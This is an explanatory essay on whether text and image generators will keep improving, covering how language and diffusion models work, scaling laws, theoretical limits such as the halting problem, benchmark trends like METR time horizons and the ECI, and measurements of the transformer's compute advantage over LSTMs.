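# Will text and image generation keep improving? The trend, the transformer precedent and the proofs of fundamental limits

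## How do text and image generators work, and what would count as a fundamental limit?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new text, images or other data resembling them. The text generators behind chatbots are large language models, and many well-known image generators are diffusion models. Both improved quickly after 2020, and people disagree about whether that will continue. Some cite the precedent of the transformer, a neural network design published in 2017 and used by most large language models since, and argue that another idea as important could arrive. Others cite proofs that transformers, language models or computers in general cannot do certain things. Press reports such as Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* have presented some of these results as hard limits on the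 technology. Judging these arguments requires knowing roughly how the generators work and what "limit" means.

### From prompt to text, and from noise to image

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary (typically tens of thousands of them) a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the prompt "So long and thanks for" and shrink the vocabulary to four words:

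| Next token | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 |

The network produces the raw scores. A formula called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds the word to the prompt and runs the network again on "So long and thanks for all". In the new table, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The program draws again and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end. Jurafsky and Martin warn that always taking the most likely token, though simpler, produces generic and often repetitive text.

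A forward pass is one run of the input through the network's layers, and it produces one new token. The number of layers is fixed, so each forward pass has the same number of successive stages of computation, however hard the question is. A model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, because later forward passes read those steps as part of their input. This is called a chain of thought, and most modern language models use it, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026). An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools such as code execution, search or a proof checker, adding the results to the text the model reads.

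To train a diffusion model, software adds random noise to real pictures in small steps, and a network learns to predict the added noise, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, usually guided by a caption.

### Loss, training compute and the scaling law

Developers train a language model on existing text, so the right next token is always known. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the table above, the loss is 0.82 if the next token in the real text is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that" (using natural logarithms). Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average loss. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true. A high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ (2026)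 puts it in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

The average loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose 44% of all the people who wrote "So long and thanks for" continued with "all", 33% with "the", and so on down the table. A perfect predictor would reproduce the table exactly, and its average loss would still be about 1.21. Information theorists call this remaining loss entropy.

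Above that floor, loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, which researchers commonly estimate as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens; *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) is one paper that does so. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. A scaling law is a fitted formula for the fall in loss, and its simplest form is

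loss = E + k·C^(−a)

where C is training compute, E is the loss that no model can remove, and k and a are positive constants that researchers fit to actual training runs. If a were 0.1, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of the gap above E. The next tenfold increase would remove a fifth of what was left. Gains never quite stop on such a curve, but each one costs ten times as much as the last. Some versions, including the one in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), split the second term into a part that shrinks with model size and a part that shrinks with data, so that a shortage of either holds the loss up.

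*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted a curve of the same shape to images and video as well as text. An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found no sign of flattening in its measurements, but noted that the trend must level off eventually because language has nonzero entropy.

E is not a ceiling on quality. A model whose loss equalled E would produce text with the same statistics as human text, which is a high standard. Developers also train models further, to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer, and E doesn't limit how much this training can improve them. E is also not one fixed number. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies it with the loss of the best possible predictor for a task, then divides it into a part that richer context can remove and a part that would remain whatever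 the context.

Another problem is that a fitted E is an estimate, and it may reflect something other than a fundamental limit. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studied networks that learn to reproduce their own input. A large enough network could in principle do this with zero error, so the researchers expected no floor. But a curve with a floor fitted the results much better, and they could not fully explain why.

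### Four kinds of limit

Papers on the limits of generative models use the word for at least four different things, and the remedies differ.

Expressivity is what a network could compute with the best possible weights, whether or not training finds them. A negative expressivity result means that no setting of the weights solves the task, so solving it requires a different design, a larger network or more steps.

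Learnability concerns whether training on a finite amount of data will find weights that work. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories of transformer ability with the behaviour of small models trained on a single task and large pretrained models. One task was parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even. Some of the theories predict that transformers can do this, and others rule it out. The small transformers failed to fit even their training examples, which suggests that the obstacle was in the training process rather than the expressivity limits that several theories had proposed. Across all the tasks, predictions of "hard" were much more accurate than predictions of "easy". That makes sense, because a prediction of "easy" often rests on weights that a theorist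 constructed by hand, and training may never find them. Haotian Ye, who worked on one of the more encouraging expressivity proofs, gave Quanta Magazine the same caution about his own result.

Cryptography gives a clearer example of the gap between what can be computed and what can be learned. A short program can compute a good cipher, but someone who sees only its inputs and outputs cannot feasibly work out the rule, and *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) cites such functions as computable but unlearnable. Theorems that show something is possible need the same scrutiny. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable family of candidate languages, a learner who sees more and more examples of an unknown language from that family can eventually generate new valid strings of it. *Language Generation* (2025) then examined how many examples the learner needs. For some standard families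 no algorithm can compute the number, and for the regular languages, a much simpler family, the number is computable but large.

The third kind of limit is resources. A task may be expressible and learnable but still require more data, chips, electricity or money than anyone has. Scaling laws concern this kind of limit. These limits shift as prices fall and methods improve, so a theorem can't establish where they will lie without a forecast of those changes.

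The last kind of limit is computability. There are problems that no computer can solve, however much time and memory it has. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses computability and statistical results to argue that no architecture or scale can eliminate hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. A limit on computability would apply to any successor to the transformer, but it applies equally to all other software, which has kept improving for decades despite it.

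### Five questions for an impossibility theorem

*The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, an essay from the conference organiser Web Directions, traces three widely shared proofs from paper to headline. The mathematics was sound in each case, but the headlines left out the assumptions. Readers can recover most of those assumptions by asking five questions.

1. Which system does the proof model? Attention, the mechanism by which each position in a text draws on the others, is awkward to analyse, so some theories replace it with a version that looks at a single position at a time. They predict that a transformer cannot tell whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. Real attention averages over many positions, and the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained learned this task, even for strings longer than those in training.

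2. Over which tasks does it range? A proof that every model fails at something needs only one bad task, and the theorist may have built that task for the purpose. It need not resemble anything a user would ask.

3. What counts as failure? Some proofs count a single wrong answer on a single input, while users mostly care how often errors occur and how bad they are. It also matters whether "I don't know" counts as an error.

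4. Does the result hold at real sizes, or only as inputs grow without bound? Theorists usually let the input become arbitrarily long, whereas a real model reads at most a fixed number of tokens, for example 256,000, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note. Binghui Peng, an author of several limit proofs, told Quanta Magazine that a larger model can solve much harder problems, but that scaling up the problems makes them hard again. Such a result leaves open whether the problems people have are already within range.

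5. Which aids does it leave out? All seven theories in the comparison by Altabaa and colleagues cover a single forward pass, without any written-out steps. Tools are a separate omission, and Web Directions stresses that working agents write and run programs and call proof checkers.

### The halting problem

An example of a fundamental limit from outside AI is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a decider existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the decider on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The verdict would be wrong either way, so the decider cannot exist.

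This theorem is very strong on the first and last questions, because it covers every program on every computer, and no tool that is itself a program helps. It is weaker on the second and third, because it requires the decider to handle all possible programs, including one designed to defeat it, and counts one wrong or missing answer as failure. Useful deciders become possible if they are allowed to answer "unknown".

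Engineers have built many tools that try to determine whether a program halts. Each year the Competition on Software Verification runs such tools on a public collection of programs. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 termination category held 2,328 C programs, some synthetic and some taken from real software, and that about two thirds of them halt on every input. A tool earns two points for correctly reporting that a program halts, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 32 points for reporting that a program halts when it can run forever. Guessing would therefore lead to a very low score, yet the best tools score well. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 2026 termination tasks included Linux device drivers.

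A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules, and its number of "states" measures the size of the table. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled whether each five-state machine with two symbols eventually stops when started on a blank tape. After redundant cases were removed, 181,385,789 machines remained. General-purpose procedures, each covering a large family of machines, settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument, which established that any of these machines still running after 47,176,870 steps will never stop. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove this.

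The limit still applies to larger machines. In 2025 the collaboration knew of some six-state machines for which the question of halting was unresolved and looked mathematically hard. Other researchers have constructed a 748-state machine that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel they cannot prove that it does. Proofs from these axioms therefore first fall short at some size between six and 748 states, and Turing's theorem alone doesn't determine which.

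## How much have text and image generation improved since 2020, and is progress slowing?

Text models have improved a great deal since 2020, and the two measures that track their progress over several years showed no sign of a slowdown as of late 2026. Both measures use tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. On work that takes judgment, models are weaker and the trend is less clear. Image generators have also improved a lot, although the score researchers long used to track them stopped being useful.

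### Two measures of text models

Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, are informative for only a few years, because they can't separate models that fail nearly every task or models that get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

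METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rates. In simplified form the curve is

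chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon describes how hard a task is. It doesn't describe how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | ECI |
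|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | – |

Most of the time horizons in the table come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

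The ECI record has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before answering. Within that period, the record rose by about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5, so growth hasn't slowed. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that METR's measure had a smaller acceleration that October.

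Claude Fable 5 set the record ECI score in June 2026, and no model released in the next eight weeks beat it. That pause is too short to be strong evidence of a slowdown. GPT-4 held the top score for nearly a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as the longest run on record. By February 2024 the top score had not risen for eleven months, and its fastest rise so far came right after.

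METR's curve isn't flattening either. It rose from 30 seconds to 12 hours in just under four years, which is about ten and a half doublings, or one every four and a half months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months.

### When the test runs out before the ability does

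The older version of METR's test shows how a benchmark can saturate while ability keeps growing. By early 2026 the newest models could do most of its 228 tasks, and METR (2026) acknowledged that few hard ones remained. The estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore had a range of 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned on its page that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. A chart of the share of tasks solved would have levelled off because there was little left to solve. METR then added much longer tasks, and the trend continued.

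The trend is more reliable than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

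METR's method assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so part of the apparent acceleration of 2024 may come from the choice of scale. The scale can't explain all of it, because the ECI also sped up and doesn't use human completion times. It also can't explain the doublings since o1, which lie beyond the easier range.

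### Reliability, judgment and real work

A 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, objects that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that METR's headline number doesn't address it. He was responding in May 2026 to the result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Putting those two values into the formula gives b = 1, and the curve would then predict 95% success only on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR has too few short tasks to check the 99% figure. It does find that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, which suggests that reliability is improving too, from a much lower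 level.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often coding agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore succeed about half the time on work that would take a person a few hours, while the best model on METR's tasks succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person about a week. Success rates also differed greatly by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

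The gap looks larger when Naam requires 80% success. He estimates that agents can then handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than expected from benchmark trends. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from those trends. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers start each task without background knowledge. An employee who already knows the code would finish sooner, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. Researchers also give agents ambiguous or impossible requests, which Naam tries to correct for. The slower growth is harder to explain, and it is the best evidence against treating METR's curve as a measure of general progress.

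Models also did poorly on two tasks that depend on judgment in METR's November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the result. Epoch AI also cautions that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks that are hard to check.

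If progress in writing prose had stalled, neither the ECI nor METR's horizon would show it, because there is no good automatic test of whether an essay is worth reading. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz still called AI models remarkably bad at writing in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter in which he also celebrated their mathematics.

METR examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of this acceleration to the company's use of AI in its research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, the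 earlier period may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR's report supports the view that progress on checkable tasks sped up, but outsiders cannot verify much of it.

### Open problems in mathematics

Open mathematical problems avoid two weaknesses of benchmarks. A model can't have memorised the answer, because nobody knew it, and there is no top score to reach. In August 2026, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* by the mathematician Gowers (2026) discussed ten major results that OpenAI had just announced in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was the first example of a non-sofic group. Groups are the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and a sofic group is one that rearrangements of finitely many objects can approximate as closely as desired. Gowers judged from talks he had attended that whether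 every group is sofic was one of the most important questions in group theory.

Another result concerns Ramsey numbers. If every two points in a set are joined by a line in one of k colours, a large enough set must contain a triangle of a single colour. With two colours this takes 6 points, and with three it takes 17. OpenAI's model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than any exponential function of k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime.

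Gowers also noticed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved by then were solved by finding counterexamples. This was true of the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and of the Jacobian conjecture, about when a map given by polynomials has an inverse of the same kind. The Ramsey result fits too, since a colouring without a single-coloured triangle shows that the number must be larger. Gowers thought that models were still worse than people at some parts of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would otherwise have produced far more results. He expected his account to date quickly, and it did. In November, as Mowshowitz reports, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved, rather than disproved, the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since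 1859.

In 2023 the best models often made mistakes in ordinary arithmetic, so these results are hard to reconcile with a plateau in text models. But they come from a field where software can check each step, and they are weak evidence of how well a model would judge a business plan or write a novel.

### Image generators

For years, researchers compared image generators by their Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It measures how closely a batch of generated pictures resembles a batch of real photographs. A network called Inception, which Google trained to sort photographs into categories, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers that describe its content. A program then compares the averages of those numbers in the two batches, and the way they vary. If there were only one number per picture, the formula would be

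FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If the real photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated pictures have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is (5 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. Lower is better, and zero means the two batches have the same mean and standard deviation. The full version does the same with all 2,048 numbers and the correlations between them.

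FID was useful while generated pictures were visibly worse than photographs. On captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, the best score improved from 12.2 for OpenAI's GLIDE in December 2021 to 7.3 for Google's Imagen in May 2022. But FID doesn't measure whether a picture matches its caption, so a generator could draw four dogs when the user asked for three without hurting its score. FID also gets worse when pictures differ from the reference photographs, even if people like them better. When Stability AI released SDXL in 2023, people preferred its pictures to those of the company's earlier models, yet its FID on COCO was worse.

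The measure also eventually reached the limit of its usefulness. On ImageNet, another standard collection, real photographs left out of the reference batch have an FID of about 1.8. By 2024 several generators scored lower than that. Their pictures were, by this measure, closer to the reference photographs than other real photographs are, so further reductions indicate very little about quality.

Many comparisons now use human votes. A website shows visitors two pictures that different systems made from the same prompt, and a formula used to rate chess players converts their choices into ratings. A 200-point lead means visitors are expected to prefer the higher-rated system about 76% of the time. The ratings reflect what people like, but they only compare systems with one another. A rising top score could reflect a better leader or weaker competition, so the ratings are better for choosing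 a system than for measuring progress over several years.

Tests of whether a picture matches its prompt are more useful for that purpose. GenEval, which Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt introduced in 2023, asks for simple scenes such as "a photo of three apples" and uses object-detection software to check the result. Two systems from 2022 and the image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in March 2025 compare as follows:

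| Requirement | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | DALL-E 2 (2022) | GPT-4o (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two objects appear | 38% | 66% | 92% |
| Correct number of objects | 35% | 49% | 85% |
| Correct relative position | 4% | 10% | 75% |
| Correct colour on each of two objects | 6% | 19% | 61% |

Lettering improved just as visibly. In 2022, a request for a shop sign usually produced letter-like shapes that spelled nothing. By 2025, the best systems could write a readable menu or poster. In the less than three years the table covers, image models went from almost never placing one object correctly beside another to doing it fairly dependably. The table ends in early 2025, so it can't show whether image generation has slowed since.

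### How forecasts of a plateau fared

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger networks and more data would not produce reliable understanding. He thought AI needed to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and programs. He now stresses that the essay was about scaling alone, and credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters and verifiers.

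That defence has some merit, because today's agents run code and use proof checkers, which makes them closer to the hybrid he recommended than to a bare network. The narrower claim is hard to test, because each new model combines greater scale with new data and training methods. The closest thing to a test is the ECI series for models without reasoning training, which rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 138 for GPT-4.5 in two years. That growth was slow, but it did not stop. The essay's title was badly wrong if read as a forecast for the technology as a whole.

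In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed MathGLM, a model with 2 billion weights trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT and 100% for a pocket calculator, but its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Marcus concluded that language models generalise from similar examples and never learn the actual procedure, and that on their own they "remain stuck". He allowed that some kind of hybrid might work.

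Multiplication is largely no longer a practical problem, since an agent can write a one-line program and run it. The success of agents with tools doesn't show whether a network can learn exact multiplication without them. But the broader inference that models weak at arithmetic would be weak at mathematics was wrong. Three years later, models were settling questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

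The reports of late 2024 were about pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In November The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to promote scaling, told Reuters that the gains from pre-training had levelled off. In a talk that December he said that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to learn from. He suggested agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers as possible successors.

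The reports about Orion look accurate. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and its ECI score was five points below that of o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks earlier. But the slowdown affected one method, and many readers took it for a slowdown in AI as a whole. Reasoning models were already raising the ECI record more than twice as fast as models without that training. Sutskever's forecast was more careful, and the shift to reasoning and agents fits it well. Pre-training hasn't ended, though. Mowshowitz notes that in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of improvements in its pre-training perplexity over time. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a fall means the models were still getting better at predicting text.

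Some forecasts overestimated progress. Naam points out that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, included a chart in which AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. On METR's scale, the best models could complete tasks that take people about a week, but only 50% of the time.

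## How large a leap did the transformer bring?

In 2017 the transformer modestly improved the quality of machine translation and greatly reduced the computation needed for it. The transformer's advantage over older designs has probably grown since, because it improves more with each increase in training compute. Estimates of the reduction in compute range from about 7-fold to several hundredfold, mainly because researchers have compared the transformer with different predecessors and at different scales.

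### The problem with recurrent networks

Before 2017, most neural systems for translating or generating text were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the current token. The most common kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM has gates, learned filters that control how much of the old summary it keeps and how much new information it adds.

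This design is slow to train because the network can't compute the 50th hidden state until it has the 49th. A 50-token sentence therefore takes 50 successive steps, even on a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once. The design also has trouble linking distant words. If the first word matters for the 50th, information about it has to survive 49 updates of the hidden state. During training, corrections have to pass back through those updates and tend to fade on the way. Gates reduce this problem but don't remove it.

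*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which does without recurrence. It uses a calculation called attention to connect every position in a text directly to every other.

### Attention step by step

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It gets each list by multiplying the token's current representation by a table of learned weights. The queries and keys determine how much each token's value contributes to the result.

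Suppose a model is processing the word "it" in "Anna dropped the glass and it broke". The query for "it" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The table shows invented keys and values for three of the words and leaves out the rest.

| Word | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| glass | (2, 1, 0, 3) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
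| it | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

1. The layer multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. For "glass" this gives 2×2 + 0×1 + 1×0 + 0×3 = 4.
2. It divides each result by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. Here that is √4 = 2.
3. Softmax, the formula that also produces next-token probabilities, turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The exponentials of 1, 2 and 0 are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, so "glass" gets 7.39/11.11, or 0.67.
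4. The layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives about (6.7, 2.4).

The new representation of "it" consists mostly of information from "glass". Training creates this link, without anyone programming it, by adjusting the weights that produce the queries, keys and values to improve the model's predictions. The numbers in a real model rarely have such a clear meaning.

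The paper writes the whole calculation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the tokens' queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, so a chip can process all the tokens of a training text together. A language model must not use later tokens while it learns to predict the next one, so it sets their scores to minus infinity, and softmax gives them a weight of zero.

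The division by √d_k keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of √d_k, which is 8 for keys of 64 numbers. Without the division, softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one token, and small changes to the scores would barely change the weights, which would slow learning. In the example, skipping the division would raise the weight of "glass" from 0.67 to 0.87.

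Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, side by side so that each can pick up different relationships. The standard version of the 2017 model had eight heads, each with keys of 64 numbers. A version with a single head of the same total size scored 0.9 points lower on translation. After attention, a small ordinary network processes each position separately. A weighted sum doesn't depend on word order, so the model also adds numbers to each token to encode its position.

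### What attention costs

Vaswani and colleagues compared how much computation different layer types need in terms of n, the number of tokens in the text, and d, the number of entries in each token's representation. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures below show only proportions.

| Layer type | Operations | With n = 50, d = 512 | Successive steps | Longest path between two tokens |
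|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | n²d | 1.3 million | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | nd² | 13 million | 50 | 50 |
| Convolutional, width 3 | 3nd² | 39 million | 1 | about 4 |

For a 50-token sentence, an attention layer needs about a tenth of the operations of a recurrent layer, and one sequential step instead of 50. But the number of operations in attention grows with the square of the text's length. Both layers need the same number at 512 tokens, and at 5,000 tokens attention needs about ten times as many as the recurrent layer. This growth hardly mattered for systems that translated one sentence at a time.

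Convolutional networks could process a whole text in parallel before the transformer, as the last row of the table shows. They combine each position with its neighbours, so distant words connect only through several layers. The transformer saves steps only on text that already exists, as in training. When it writes, it still needs a forward pass for each new token.

### The results of 2017

The researchers tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The ensembles in the table below combine the predictions of several separately trained models, which improves the score but multiplies the computation needed.

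| System | English–German BLEU | Training FLOPs | English–French BLEU | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google, recurrent) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble (convolutional) | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

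In English-to-German translation, the big transformer scored 28.4, compared with 26.36 for the best earlier ensemble. The base model also beat that ensemble, using about 1/23 of its training compute. The base model trained in 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics chips.

The English–French results were more mixed. The base model scored 38.1, below every earlier system in the comparison, although those systems used at least 30 times as much compute. The big model scored 41.8 according to the abstract and the results table, but 41.0 according to the running text. The higher figure beats the best earlier ensemble, and the lower one falls just short of it. The compute figures are rough because the researchers multiplied training time by the number of chips and an estimate of each chip's speed.

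A gain of two BLEU points was a clear improvement, but smaller than the leap people now associate with the transformer. The unusual result was how little computation the model took to train.

### Measuring the saving directly

Researchers express such savings as a compute-equivalent gain, or how many times more training compute the older method would need to match the newer one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this gain by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same collection of web pages. The LSTMs followed one of the best recipes from just before the transformer. The team tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) separately for each design, and checked that a two-layer LSTM did no better than the one-layer version used.

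The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much at the larger end of the tests. The advantage grew because the transformer's scaling law is steeper. Both designs fit the simple scaling law, loss = E + k·C^(−a), with E at 1.9, but a is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes 19% of the transformer's gap above 1.9 and 14% of the LSTM's. With these exponents, the compute-equivalent gain nearly doubles every time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

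Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold. In the team's reconstruction, the total gain since the LSTM reaches 3,360-fold by 2023. The switch to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, and later refinements and a better balance between model size and training data contribute the remaining factor of about 9.5. Because the factors multiply, it is fairer to divide the credit using logarithms, which gives the switch 72% of the total.

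Only the range from 7.9 to 29 was measured. The largest transformer in the tests had 29 million weights, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's 175 billion, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, calls the step from these tests to the largest models a heroic extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the exponents greatly change the result of such an extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and held the losses at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860.

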